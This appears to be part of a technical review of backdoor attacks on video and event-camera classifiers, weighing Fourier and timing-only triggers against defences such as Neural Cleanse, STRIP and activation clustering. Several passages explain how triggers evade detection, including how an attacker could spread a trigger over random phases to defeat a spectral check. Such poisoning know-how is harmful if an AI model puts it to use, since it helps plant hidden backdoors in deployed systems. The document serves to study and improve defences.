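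### Three meanings of "frame-wise"

People could call any of these defences frame-wise on video, but the word covers three different procedures:

- The defender searches for one pattern and copies it to every frame. The network still processes a whole clip, but the search leaves out every pattern that changes.
- The defender inspects each frame separately. This keeps the content of every frame but loses their order and any relation between them. A stutter like Hammoud and colleagues' frame lag would go unnoticed.
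- The defender averages the frames, or the features calculated from them, before looking for anything unusual. Averaging frames removes changes that cancel out. Averaging features has a less predictable effect.

Li and colleagues refer to examining frames individually, but their argument applies better to a copied pattern or an average than to single-frame inspection. The table shows the difference using the change to one pixel in each of four frames. The best constant copy is the single value with the smallest squared error from those changes, which is always their average.

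| Change in each frame | Best constant copy | Largest change in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +4, 0, 0, 0 | +1 | 4 |
| +2, −1, 0, −1 | 0 | 2 |

Varying over time is not enough to hide a trigger from a search for constant patterns. The flash in the middle row varies, but a constant copy still captures a quarter of its energy. A constant copy captures none of the energy of the pattern in the bottom row, the small Fourier example from earlier, because that pattern's changes add up to zero.

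### Why the Fourier trigger cancels out

At any one pixel, the part of a wave with temporal index k that depends on time is e^(2πikt/T). Added up over all T frames, it gives

Σ e^(2πikt/T) = (1 − e^(2πik)) / (1 − e^(2πik/T)) = 0.

The numerator is zero because e^(2πik) = 1 for every whole number k. The formula holds unless k is 0 or another multiple of T, in which case the wave equals 1 in every frame and the sum is T.

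A trigger p made only of waves with non-zero temporal frequencies sums to zero over the frames at every pixel, so adding it to a video leaves the average of the frames unchanged, as long as nothing rounds or clips the pixel values.

It is also orthogonal to every constant pattern. If c(y, x) is a pattern with the same value in all frames, then

Σ p(t, y, x) c(y, x) = Σ c(y, x) [Σ p(t, y, x)] = 0,

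where the sum in square brackets runs over the frames. The squared distance between the two patterns is then

‖p − c‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖c‖².

So every constant pattern except zero is further from the trigger than no pattern at all. Neural Cleanse assumes that the smallest change that makes the model predict the target class is no larger than the trigger. That holds only if the search includes the trigger. If the defender searches only constant patterns, the target class may not have a small mask.

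How well this fits Li and colleagues' trigger depends on what the puzzling indices 35 to 44 mean. If they wrap round to 3 to 12, the cancellation is exact. If the program instead chose 25 random temporal indices, zero was probably among them, but a constant pattern could capture only about 4% of the energy. If it extended the clip to 100 frames and kept the first 32, that share would be about 0.2%.

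The standard cosine transform gives the same cancellation for non-zero frequencies, but the wavelet trigger would brighten the same pixels in five of the 32 frames if the program used the printed indexing. The average of those pixels would rise by about 4.4 grey levels, and a constant pattern could capture 16% of the trigger's energy. Nothing makes the random version cancel out either. If the wavelet and random versions also evade a search for constant patterns, cancellation can't fully explain why.

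### What the argument does not rule out

The argument applies to the trigger before the program turns it into valid pixels. Taking the magnitude makes every change in a black area positive, so the average rises there. Rounding can also shift the average. For example, changes of +1.2, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 add up to zero, but they round to +1, 0, 0 and 0. Most of the Fourier trigger's energy lies in a few frames and the rest is very faint, so rounding could leave a small trace in the average.

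A defender can also search for patterns that change over time. This search covers the Fourier trigger whichever transform the attacker used, because the trigger is essentially a fixed clip added to the video. A 32-frame clip has only 32 temporal frequencies, and its pixels can represent all of them, although Li and colleagues suggest that even a defender who knew the transform would face an infinite range of frequencies.

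A search over all T frames of a clip has T times as many unknowns as a search for a constant pattern, but it does not necessarily take T times as much computation per step. Both searches calculate how each pixel of each frame affects the loss, and the constant-pattern search then sums these effects over the frames. The greater difficulty is that the full search also has more ways to make the network predict classes without a backdoor. The patterns found for those classes may then shrink too, which would make the target class stand out less.

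Single frames still contain part of the trigger, and the first holds almost a third of its energy. A detector that looks for unusual textures in still images might find it there. Averaging over a few frames instead of the whole clip would also preserve part of the trigger. In the four-frame example, the first two changes are +2 and −1, which average to +0.5.

The network may also react to a constant pattern that looks nothing like the trigger. When Wang and colleagues tried to recover visible image triggers from two face-recognition networks, the patterns they found were in a different place from the real triggers and less than a fifth of their size, but still exposed the target class. A video network that detects the Fourier trigger's stripes regardless of their motion might also respond to still stripes.

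Such a response doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class. In one case, the pattern for the class "airplane" looked like an actual aeroplane. A high index therefore doesn't show that the search recovered the trigger. The search can also get stuck and miss the kind of patch it was meant to find, so a low index doesn't show that the trigger's changes over time defeated it.

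Finally, averaging features can preserve a trigger that averaging frames would cancel. Suppose a neuron responds only to positive changes, as many neurons in these networks do. For the changes +2, −1, 0 and −1, its responses are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The changes average zero, but the responses average 0.5. If a network's final layer receives only averaged features, a trigger that changes a clip's label must also change those averages. Averaging therefore can't have erased the trigger, though activation clustering may still fail to separate clean clips from triggered ones.

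## What happened when the defences were tested?

Li and colleagues tested eight image defences against the Fourier trigger, and it got past all of them, as they had predicted for a trigger spread over time. However, triggers that look the same in every frame also got past several of these defences, so the tests alone don't show that the Fourier trigger got past them because it was spread over time.

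All the tests used SlowFast on UCF-101, with a fifth of each class poisoned. Li and colleagues trained one network for the Fourier trigger and one for each of the five image triggers, which they put on every frame. (The calculations in this section follow from their results and printed settings. They do not report them.)

### Finding the backdoor

The first three rows of the table give the anomaly index of the true target class, where a value above 2 counts as a detection. The STRIP row gives the share of triggered clips that STRIP caught at a threshold that also flagged 15% of clean clips. The last row gives the share of poisoned training clips that activation clustering caught.

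| Defence | Fourier | BadNet | Blend | SIG | WaNet | FTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, index | 0.1 | 134.1 | 173.1 | 269.2 | 166.7 | 3.4 |
| PT-RED, index | 1.6 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 23.5 | 2.7 |
| TABOR, index | 0.2 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 120.6 | 1.9 |
| STRIP, % caught | 25.7 | 93.5 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Activation clustering, % caught | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 22.3 | 0.0 |

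Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and TABOR, which all use trigger inversion, missed the Fourier trigger. With Neural Cleanse and TABOR, the target class looked like an ordinary class. The same three methods detected the image triggers in 14 of 15 tests. In the remaining test, TABOR missed FTrojan with an index of 1.9, although Li and colleagues write that existing methods detected every attack except their own.

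Some of the 14 detections are marginal. PT-RED gave an index of 2.3 to SIG and 2.7 to FTrojan. If the program left out the usual constant of 1.4826, as the printed description does, including it would lower these values to about 1.6 and 1.8, and PT-RED would have missed both triggers.

An index just above 2 may also be noise. Without the constant, about 18% of ordinary classes would exceed 2 if the values followed a normal distribution, or nearly two in a search of ten. Li and colleagues report the index only for the true target class, not how many of the other nine classes exceeded the threshold or what happened when they searched a network without a backdoor. So it is unclear how often these methods would wrongly flag a class.

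The index also doesn't distinguish unusually small masks from unusually large ones, because the procedure Li and colleagues describe omits Neural Cleanse's condition that the mask be smaller than the median. FTrojan's index of 3.4 could therefore come from an unusually large mask, which would not normally suggest a backdoor.

### Detection without recovering the trigger

The very large indices are also surprising. SIG's stripes cover the whole frame, and Li and colleagues measured Neural Cleanse masks by counting their non-zero pixels, so a search that recovered the stripes would have given the target class one of the largest masks possible. Instead, SIG's index was twice that of BadNet, whose trigger is a small white square.

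There are two likely explanations. The search may have found a much smaller pattern that also made the network predict the target class. Or the masks of the ten classes may have been so similar in size that a slight difference produced a huge index. The mask sizes would show which is correct, but the paper does not report them.

If the first explanation is right, Neural Cleanse exposed these backdoors without recovering their triggers. The WaNet result also suggests this, because its index was 166.7 even though a warp depends on the picture and no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. The Fourier backdoor might also have had a constant pattern that could substitute for its trigger. A constant copy of the trigger itself would not work, because the trigger cancels out over time, but that doesn't explain why the search found no other small pattern that did.

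### A faint trigger can be hard to find even if it never changes

FTrojan is the most useful comparison with the Fourier trigger because it is also faint but puts the same pattern on every frame. Its indices were far lower than those of most other image triggers.

PT-RED's result for FTrojan is especially informative. PT-RED looks for the smallest added pattern that changes a video's label. By PT-RED's measure of size and the reported PSNR, FTrojan's pattern is about a twelfth the size of BadNet's white square on a mid-grey video. FTrojan's pattern is also constant, so PT-RED's search includes it whether or not the search allows patterns that change over time.

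The target class had an index of 2.7 with FTrojan and 13.5 with BadNet. If PT-RED had found FTrojan's pattern, the target class should have stood out much more than it did with BadNet. The search probably settled on a much larger pattern, which the time dimension can't explain.

There are two reasons for caution. First, FTrojan had the lowest ASR of the six triggers, at 83.4%, so a pattern that meets PT-RED's success target might have to be stronger than the trigger itself. Even if it were three times as strong, FTrojan would still be only a quarter the size of the white square. Second, the index also depends on the patterns found for the other nine classes, which differ between networks.

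The Fourier trigger is about a seventh the size of the white square by the same measure. PT-RED may have missed it for the same reason it nearly missed FTrojan.

### Did the searches allow the pattern to change over time?

How to interpret the low indices depends on whether the searches let the pattern change from frame to frame. If they allowed only constant patterns, their failure fits the cancellation argument. Otherwise, the Fourier trigger was among the possible patterns, and the searches would have missed it because it was hard to find.

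The paper's appendix and Li and colleagues' poster leave this open, and without published code, nobody else can check.

The amount of computation a search needs doesn't show whether it looks for a constant pattern or one that changes between frames. Hammoud and colleagues chose not to test trigger inversion because they assumed that the defender would need a pattern of 32 × 224 × 224 × 3 values, or about 4.8 million, instead of the 150,528 needed for a still image. They expected this search to need a lot of computation and be hard to solve. Li and colleagues also describe inversion as extremely compute-intensive. But a search for a constant pattern would also be slow, because it has to run the video network on whole clips at every step.

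Li and colleagues left out several popular repair methods, including I-BAU, because they required too much computation. They left out UNICORN for the same reason. UNICORN is meant to reconstruct both the trigger and the attacker's transform, using neural networks to approximate the transform and its inverse. They add that UNICORN can't be used to detect whether a network has a backdoor.

### STRIP missed faint triggers of both kinds

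STRIP caught at least 93.5% of clips with BadNet, Blend or SIG, the three most visible triggers. It caught about a quarter of clips with WaNet, FTrojan or the Fourier trigger. Flagging 15% of all clips at random would have caught 15% of the clips with these last three triggers, so STRIP did only slightly better than chance on them.

The Fourier trigger was no harder to catch than the other two. STRIP caught 25.7% of its clips, compared with 24.5% for WaNet and 24.9% for FTrojan. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how noticeable the triggers are, and their figures support that explanation better than one based on time.

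Hammoud and colleagues also tested STRIP on UCF-101, but got a different result for FTrojan. When they blended clips carrying BadNet or FTrojan triggers with clean ones, the entropy was unusually low, which made both triggers detectable. They plotted the entropies but didn't give detection rates, so the results can't be compared directly.

The results probably disagree partly because one network had learned the trigger better. FTrojan had an ASR of over 99% on Hammoud and colleagues' I3D network, against 83.4% on Li and colleagues' SlowFast. A network that responds more reliably to a trigger may keep responding when STRIP's blending halves the trigger's strength. The attackers may also have used FTrojan at different strengths, but under either explanation STRIP's success depends on more than the type of trigger.

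In Hammoud and colleagues' tests, the triggers that resemble ordinary video faults got past STRIP. The entropies of clips containing these triggers had about the same distribution as those of clean clips. Frame lag may have escaped because of the blending itself. If one of two overlaid clips stutters while the other moves smoothly, the blend as a whole no longer stutters, so the network may not recognise the trigger. Timing could plausibly help a trigger escape in this way, but Hammoud and colleagues did not test that explanation.

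### Activation clustering removed the wrong clips

Activation clustering caught no clips poisoned with the Fourier trigger, BadNet, Blend or FTrojan, four of Li and colleagues' six triggers. Yet for each of the four, it removed between 7.8% and 9.8% of the genuine clips, so the cluster it treated as poison contained only genuine clips.

This failure is expected when poisoned clips far outnumber genuine ones in the target class. Removing the larger cluster instead would not have helped much. It contained all the poisoned clips and more than 90% of the genuine ones, so the defender would have removed nearly the whole class.

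The method caught slightly more of the poisoned clips from SIG (34.9%) and WaNet (22.3%). Li and colleagues conclude that it fails on all six attacks. They applied it only to the true target class, so even a defender who knew that class would have kept most of the poisoned clips.

Hammoud and colleagues had more success with a version that compares the training clips with clean test clips. With 10% of UCF-101 poisoned, it caught 33.8% of the poisoned clips for BadNet, 34.2% for SIG and 34.1% for FTrojan. It also removed 13% to 15.2% of the clean clips.

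They call this a partial success, but it would probably not have stopped the attacks. Removing a third of the poison leaves between 6% and 8% of the training set poisoned, depending on how many clean clips the defender also removes. Li and colleagues' Fourier attack exceeded an ASR of 90% on two of their networks with only 5% of the training set poisoned.

The method caught none of the clips with frame lag or motion blur. Timing can't explain both failures, because lag exists only across frames but blur is visible in a single frame. Both triggers alter only a few frames, while BadNet, SIG and FTrojan were applied to all 32. Running the defences on image triggers that cover only a few frames would show whether the number of frames matters, but Hammoud and colleagues did not do this.

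### Repairing the network

The next table shows the results of Li and colleagues' attempts to remove the backdoors. The first column gives the ASR without a defence, in per cent. The others give the ASR after each repair, then the change in clean accuracy in percentage points. A successful repair brings the ASR close to zero and reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

| Trigger | No defence | Decoupled training | Distillation | Fine-pruning | Unlearning |
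|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 97.9 | 97.3 / −39.1 | 86.1 / −5.6 | 86.8 / −0.2 | 97.9 / 0.0 |
| BadNet | 98.6 | 99.7 / −51.7 | 98.3 / −1.3 | 61.7 / −0.5 | 49.3 / −6.1 |
| Blend | 99.4 | 99.6 / −43.9 | 99.9 / −18.8 | 92.9 / −0.2 | 84.9 / −5.5 |
| SIG | 99.9 | 99.9 / −46.6 | 99.9 / −3.7 | 96.8 / −0.4 | 22.9 / −3.0 |
| WaNet | 95.3 | 50.1 / −35.1 | 2.1 / −1.5 | 89.7 / −1.2 | 1.1 / −1.2 |
| FTrojan | 83.4 | 68.7 / −54.4 | 1.2 / +6.5 | 8.0 / +3.1 | 0.7 / −0.8 |

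The Fourier trigger still had an ASR of at least 86% after every repair. But after decoupled training, distillation and pruning, three of the five image triggers had a higher ASR. The Fourier trigger had the highest ASR only after unlearning.

Decoupled training cut the accuracy of all six networks to between 22.2% and 46.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that video networks and datasets may be too complex for this defence. However, they skipped its last stage, which corrects for the false labels that the final layers learn from, and that is at least as likely a cause. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full method.

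Distillation cut the attack success rate to 2.1% for WaNet and 1.2% for FTrojan, but only to 86.1% for the Fourier trigger. This is the best evidence in the table that the Fourier trigger has an advantage over other faint triggers. Before distillation, the networks had learned WaNet almost as well as the Fourier trigger, so weaker learning of the other triggers can't explain the whole gap.

Spreading a trigger over time may not explain why it survives distillation, because BadNet, Blend and SIG are constant over time and also survived, with attack success rates above 98%. No test had the defender simply continue training on clean clips. FTrojan's network gained 6.5 points of accuracy during distillation, which suggests that its original ten epochs had left it undertrained. Further clean training alone might have made it forget a faint trigger.

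Fine-pruning, which removed 10% of the neurons in one layer, nearly eliminated the FTrojan backdoor and weakened BadNet's, but the other four triggers kept an attack success rate of at least 86.8%. No network lost more than 1.2 points of accuracy, so a defender could have removed more neurons.

Hammoud and colleagues pruned further on Kinetics-Sounds. They removed the least active neurons until clean accuracy was no better than random guessing, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed very high for both image and natural triggers. The high ASR may be misleading at that extreme, because a ruined network that assigns every clip to class 0, the target class, would have an ASR of 100% whether or not the clips contained a trigger. But pruning still failed as a repair, because accuracy fell before the ASR did.

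The network with the Fourier trigger has the same accuracy (81.0%) and attack success rate (97.9%) before and after unlearning. Unlearning involves further training, which changed both figures for all the other networks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if neither had changed by even a tenth of a point here.

Li and colleagues don't explain the match. Perhaps they skipped the repair on this network because PT-RED had found no backdoor, and repeated the original figures. If so, the 97.9% reflects only PT-RED's failure to detect the backdoor, not how well the trigger resists unlearning.

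The detection threshold would then matter a great deal, because PT-RED supplied the patterns for unlearning and it barely detected SIG and FTrojan. Unlearning reduced SIG's ASR from 99.9% to 22.9% and FTrojan's from 83.4% to 0.7%. With the usual constant in the index, PT-RED would have missed both attacks, and the table would have shown no repair for either. The obvious test is to unlearn PT-RED's pattern for class 0 in the Fourier network despite the index of 1.6.

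### Are triggers on every frame easy to catch?

Hammoud and colleagues put image triggers on every frame and concluded that image defences are not effective on video. Li and colleagues describe the same triggers as vulnerable to existing defences. They base this claim on trigger inversion, which Hammoud and colleagues never tried, and the two groups' other tests were mostly different too.

The two groups largely agree where their tests overlap. Activation clustering missed most of the poisoned samples in both studies. Pruning failed on every trigger in one study and on most triggers in the other. STRIP caught BadNet in both. The groups disagree mainly about how well STRIP works against FTrojan.

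Trigger inversion and STRIP easily catch a visible image trigger that appears on every frame. The other defences often miss such triggers, so an attacker who gets past them with a trigger spread over time has gained little from spreading it.

### The missing comparison

Spreading the trigger over time could still be what defeats trigger inversion. The Fourier trigger differs from BadNet in both its spread over time and its visibility, so testing this requires separating the two. The inversion results cover three of the four combinations.

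| | Same on every frame | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to see** | BadNet, Blend and SIG: caught in all nine tests, once narrowly | Not tested |
| **Faint** | FTrojan: caught in two of three tests, both by small margins | Fourier trigger: missed in all three tests |

(WaNet falls between the two rows. All three methods caught it by a wide margin.)

The first column suggests that faintness alone greatly weakens detection. Comparing FTrojan with the Fourier trigger suggests that spreading a trigger over time may weaken it further, but the two triggers also differ in pattern, strength and ASR, any of which could explain the gap.

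Li and colleagues' method could produce a better comparison. An attacker who changes only coefficients with a temporal index of 0 gets a pattern that is the same in every frame. If the attacker kept the same 625 spatial combinations and raised δ from 50,000 to about 158,000, this constant trigger would have the same total energy as the Fourier trigger, with a typical change of 1.7 grey levels. The defender would then run the same searches on two networks, one trained with each trigger.

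If the searches found the constant trigger but missed the Fourier one, the likely cause would be that the Fourier trigger changes over time. If they missed both, the triggers' faintness would be enough to explain the result. A second constant pattern that fades in and out with the Fourier trigger's bursts at the start and end of the clip would show whether concentrating most of the energy in a few frames matters.

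Filling the empty cell in the table would require running trigger inversion on visible triggers that change from frame to frame. Hammoud and colleagues had already made such triggers, including a white square that moves around, but neither group ran this test on them. If the searches missed the moving square, that would be strong evidence that change over time can defeat them even when the trigger isn't faint.

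Li and colleagues also did not test the defences against the cosine, wavelet or random versions of their trigger. Testing the wavelet version would be particularly useful if the program followed the printed indexing, because that version's changes would then not cancel out over the clip. If a search missed it too, that would suggest a cause other than cancellation.

Any new test should also cover more than one network and dataset, and repeat the training. All the detection results above come from a single SlowFast network per trigger. The defender searched only ten classes. With the threshold as described, searching all 101 could produce about 18 false alarms. PT-RED also appears to have been simplified, since Li and colleagues describe one search per class instead of one for each pair of classes. They took most of the defences' settings from the original papers, which had chosen them for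 images. Some of the failures may therefore come from settings that suit video poorly rather than from the trigger.

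## Can a defence that keeps the time axis catch these triggers?

The cleanest test so far, Riaño and colleagues' *Temporal Poisoning*, uses recordings from a different kind of camera. A trigger in these recordings can consist of timing alone, so summing a recording over time erases the trigger completely. Riaño and colleagues compared defences that discard the time axis at different points with one that measures timing directly.

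### A trigger made only of timing

An event camera records an event whenever a pixel's brightness changes, instead of recording whole frames. Each event gives the pixel's position, the time and whether the pixel became brighter or darker. Riaño and colleagues divide each recording into 16 equal time steps and count the events at each pixel in each step. They add up each pixel's 16 counts to get what they call the rate frame, a single picture of how active each pixel was.

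A spiking neural network processes these steps in order. Each neuron adds its input to a stored value. When that value crosses a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and the value resets to zero. In many such networks, part of the stored value leaks away at every step. Suppose half of it leaks away each step, the threshold is 1, and two inputs of 0.6 arrive. If they arrive together, the stored value reaches 1.2 and the neuron spikes. If they arrive one step apart, the value reaches only 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the neuron does not spike, although the total input is the same.

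The attacker changes only the time t of each event in a recording of length Δ. Riaño and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- "Concentrate" squeezes all the events into one of the 16 steps: t becomes t₀ + (w/Δ)t, where w is the length of a step.
- "Front-load" moves events towards the start, in these tests into the first four steps: t becomes Δ(t/Δ)^γ, with γ above 1.
- "Shift" delays everything by eight steps, and events that run past the end wrap round to the start: t becomes (t + δ) mod Δ.

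No event disappears or moves to another pixel, so the rate frame is identical with and without the trigger. The full recording looks very different, though. "Concentrate" leaves 15 of the 16 steps empty.

### How well the attack worked

This is a clean-label attack, so the attacker re-times only recordings of the target class. Riaño and colleagues tested it on two image collections converted to events, N-MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10-DVS (objects), and on DVS-Gesture, a set of hand-gesture recordings. They poisoned 10% of the target class in the first two datasets and 50% in DVS-Gesture, which was only 48 recordings. For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network and a small transformer three times each.

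The table gives average results in per cent. The last three columns show clean accuracy first and the attack success rate (ASR) second.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy without poisoning | Concentrate | Front-load | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 99 | 99 / 100 | 99 / 69 | 99 / 22 |
| N-MNIST, transformer | 99 | 97 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 0 |
| DVS-Gesture, convolutional | 78 | 77 / 84 | 77 / 73 | 77 / 2 |
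| DVS-Gesture, transformer | 93 | 70 / 100 | 67 / 53 | 68 / 3 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | 62 | 54 / 78 | 54 / 100 | 55 / 5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 60 | 49 / 63 | 46 / 100 | 48 / 4 |

At least one trigger reached 100% attack success in five of the six cases. The same triggers made an unpoisoned N-MNIST network predict the target class at most 1.2% of the time, so the backdoor comes from the poisoning. Zhao and colleagues did not run this control for their optimised patch.

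The "Shift" trigger almost always failed. It keeps most events the same distance apart in time, whereas the other two triggers crowd them together. Riaño and colleagues conclude that the networks learn a change in how events coincide, and attribute this to how the neurons store their input. Leakage of that stored input can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network for N-MNIST has no leakage. Timing still matters there, since a neuron that receives a large burst fires once and discards the excess.

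Three of the six networks lost a lot of clean accuracy, although the paper's conclusion describes it as preserved in most configurations. The gesture transformer lost 23 to 26 points. It lost 25 even with "shift", which produced almost no backdoor, so learning the backdoor can't be the main cause. The second phase of training, which uses the poisoned data, may have reduced accuracy in some other way.

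### Which defences found it

None of the established defences was designed for data with a time axis, so Riaño and colleagues had to choose where each would collapse the 16 time steps into one. For methods that detect suspicious recordings, the table gives the share of triggered or poisoned recordings caught when the method wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Random guessing would catch 1%.

| Defence | What happens to the time axis | Result |
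|---|---|---|
| STRIP, blending rate frames | Averaged before blending | 1% caught in every test |
| STRIP, blending step by step | Kept in the blend | 2% or less, except 8% in one test |
| Activation clustering | Features averaged over time | No reliable detection |
| Spectral signatures | Features averaged over time | 83–100% for "concentrate" and "front-load" on two networks, unreliable on the other four |
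| Neural Cleanse, constant pattern | One pattern copied to every step | Target class flagged in 2 of 18 runs |
| Neural Cleanse, per-step search | Strength may vary from step to step | Burst recovered on all six networks |
| Pruning | Neuron activity averaged over time | ASR unchanged on three networks, down by at most 28 points on the others |
| Event count per step | Kept | 100% for "concentrate" and "front-load", 93–94% for "shift" |

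STRIP could not detect the trigger from rate frames, because its input was the same with and without the trigger. But it also failed when the timing was preserved. Riaño and colleagues explain that the events of the clean recording fill in the gaps and hide the burst. This may also be why STRIP missed Hammoud and colleagues' frame lag.

Averaging over time did less harm when it came later. Spectral signatures use features averaged over time, yet they found almost all the poisoned recordings with the convolutional networks for N-MNIST and DVS-Gesture. In that test, the clean recordings had been randomly augmented and the poisoned ones had not, which could have made the two groups easier to separate. Riaño and colleagues augmented both groups to check, and the separation remained perfect on both networks.

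The two versions of Neural Cleanse give the most direct evidence about trigger inversion. On the three convolutional networks, the search for a constant pattern never produced an anomaly index above 0.47. The trigger was as strong as it could be, so faintness can't explain the failure, though it might for the Fourier trigger. This experiment is close to the inversion test that is missing for ordinary video.

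On the N-MNIST transformer, the constant search flagged the target class in two of three runs. It could not have found the real trigger, so some small constant pattern must also have made the model predict the target class. On the gesture transformer, the search once flagged a class that was not the target.

The per-step search multiplies each time step by its own number and looks for the set of 16 numbers that makes the network predict the target class. It found a burst every time, so inversion can recover a timing trigger if the search includes time. But it does not determine whether a network has a backdoor, because Riaño and colleagues recovered one set of numbers per network instead of comparing classes. The results table also has no unpoisoned network for comparison.

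### Counting events at each step

The detector that worked best doesn't use the network, so a company could run it on training data before training. It calculates the share of a recording's events in each of the 16 steps and computes five numbers from these shares. Three measure how concentrated the events are, the fourth measures how far the shares differ from the clean average, and the fifth measures how far the recording seems to have rotated in time. The detector compares each number with its 99th percentile among 2,000 clean recordings and scores the recording by the number furthest above that limit.

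Its success against "concentrate" is unsurprising, because that trigger puts all of a recording's events in one step, which this method cannot miss. Riaño and colleagues also warn that they chose the five numbers to suit these kinds of trigger, so the result does not show whether it would catch an attacker who keeps the numbers normal. Such an attacker could, for example, move events on the left of the picture earlier and an equal number on the right later, keeping the count at each step the same.

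### What carries over to ordinary video

If a defence receives the same input with and without the trigger, no threshold or extra computation will help it. A defence that averages the frames receives nearly the same input with and without the Fourier trigger, because the trigger cancels out over the clip apart from the effects of rounding and clipping.

The event counter does not carry over so easily. Its nearest equivalent for ordinary video would measure the total brightness of each frame, and the Fourier trigger leaves that unchanged too. Each of its waves is a set of stripes whose bright and dark parts cancel within every frame. (The exception is a wave with both spatial indices equal to zero, which the attacker would rarely draw. This and the other calculations about the Fourier trigger below follow from the printed settings, with wrapped indices, and Li and colleagues do not report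 them.)

Measuring each frame's contrast would barely help against the Fourier trigger, which changes a typical pixel in the first frame by 5.5 grey levels. If the frame's pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the trigger raises it to 50.3, an increase far smaller than the normal variation between videos. The event triggers rearrange everything in the recording, whereas the Fourier trigger adds a little to an otherwise intact picture.

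Frame lag is a closer match, because it also changes timing and leaves single frames unchanged. If the lag repeats a frame exactly, the difference between neighbouring frames drops to zero, and a simple filter could check for that. The filter would also flag clean videos that stutter.

### Checking a clip's frequencies

A defender could check a clip for the Fourier trigger by examining the coefficients that the attacker changed. The defender doesn't know which frequencies those are, as Li and colleagues object, but this matters less here than in a search for the trigger itself. One Fourier transform gives all 1.6 million coefficients of a clip's colour channel, and the defender can check each one for unusually large values.

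Suppose the fine detail in a clip behaves like random noise of two grey levels. The coefficients that describe it have a typical size of 2 × √N ≈ 2,500, where N is the number of pixels in the clip. The attacker adds 50,000 to a coefficient, and converting the clip back to real pixel values leaves about 25,000 on that coefficient and 25,000 on its mirror image. Each addition is about ten times the typical size. In pure noise, the largest of 1.6 million coefficients would be about four times the typical size.

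A change too faint to see could therefore be obvious in the spectrum, because the attacker concentrates it in 0.4% of the coefficients. Unlike noise, real video contains movement and large shapes, which also produce large coefficients and would hide some of the altered ones. But most of the attacker's randomly chosen waves are fine stripes, and ordinary pictures have little energy at those frequencies.

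An attacker who expected this check could spread the trigger over all the coefficients with random phases. At the same total strength, each coefficient would gain about 2,200, which is no more than the assumed noise. The trigger would look like faint static, and the check would miss it.

A company with the poisoned training set could still catch that version by averaging across clips instead of across frames. If it averages all the clips labelled "waving", frame by frame, their different contents blur together, but the trigger remains because it is almost the same each time. If a pixel's brightness varies by 60 grey levels from one clip to the next, averaging 2,000 unrelated clips reduces that variation to about 1.3, so the Fourier trigger's first frame, at 5.5 grey levels, would stand out. Subtracting the average over time would remove static backgrounds without affecting the trigger.

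The company could then add the resulting pattern to clean clips of other actions and see whether the network classifies them as "waving". That would test the suspicion directly, without a search. The method needs many poisoned clips and a trigger that lines up from clip to clip. An attacker could defeat it by varying the trigger or by adding it before the software picks a random stretch of the video.

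Neither Li and colleagues nor Hammoud and colleagues tested a spectral check over time or an average of this kind against a video backdoor.

### Searching for a whole clip

A user who receives only a finished network has no poisoned clips to average, so they have to search for the trigger. The direct approach is to run PT-RED's search for a small added pattern but let the pattern vary from frame to frame. Li and colleagues may have done this, but it isn't clear from their paper, so their results can't count as a test of full-clip inversion.

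The per-step search from *Temporal Poisoning* would not be enough, because it multiplies each frame by a single number. This only makes the whole frame brighter or darker, so it cannot produce moving stripes.

A cheaper compromise is to search a few frames at a time:

| Frames in the search | Unknown values | Share of the Fourier trigger's energy |
|---|---|---|
| The first frame | 150,528 | 31% |
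| The first three and the last two | 752,640 | 90% |
| All 32 | 4,816,896 | 100% |

The search over one frame has as many unknowns as an ordinary search on a still image, and the defender could repeat it for each of the 32 frames. This would work only if the network reacts to the part of the trigger in that frame. Nobody has tested whether it does for the Fourier trigger, although a single frame was enough for some of Hammoud and colleagues' image triggers.

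Any such search also needs a comparison with unpoisoned networks, which small patterns may fool too.

### UNICORN and the cost of learning a transform

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, designed a search for triggers that an attacker adds in some other representation of an image, such as colour filters or warps. The defender doesn't know the representation, so the search has to find that too. UNICORN uses one neural network, P, to convert the image into the unknown representation and another, Q, to convert it back:

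x̃ = Q((1 − m)P(x) + mτ).

Here m is a mask, τ is the trigger's content and x̃ is the triggered image. P and Q are U-Nets, a type of network that turns one image into another. The search adjusts P, Q, m and τ together until the backdoored network gives x̃ the target label.

Two such flexible networks could easily find a distortion that fools the classifier without having anything to do with the backdoor. The search therefore has four constraints:

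- Converting an image and converting it back must nearly reproduce it.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the representation.
- The result must look like the original, with a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.85.
- Part of the classifier's internal response must be enough to produce the target label, even when the rest comes from a different image.

The last constraint matters most. On one network, the recovered triggers worked 94.3% of the time with it and 64.6% without it. Across eight attacks and nine network designs, the recovered triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. On a warp trigger, Neural Cleanse's recovered pattern worked 61.9% of the time, while UNICORN's worked almost every time.

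All of these tests used still images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls UNICORN a robust solution for analysing and defending against backdoors and cites the same image results.

Li and colleagues' objection that UNICORN needs too much computation for video is reasonable, although they give no running time. A 32-frame clip has 32 times as many values as an ImageNet picture of the same resolution, and each step of the search runs two U-Nets as well as the video classifier. The search must also be repeated for each class, which requires 202 U-Nets for UCF-101, or 20,200 if the backdoor might affect only one source class and the defender has to check every pair of source and target classes.

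But the objection barely applies to the Fourier trigger, because that trigger is essentially a fixed clip, which a defender can search for without learning a transform. UNICORN would be more useful against a video version of WaNet, whose effect depends on the picture.

UNICORN might be poorly suited to a trigger this faint. Its first constraint allows P and Q an error of 0.01. If that is an average per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the allowed error is about 2.6 grey levels, which is more than the 1.7 by which the Fourier trigger changes a typical pixel.

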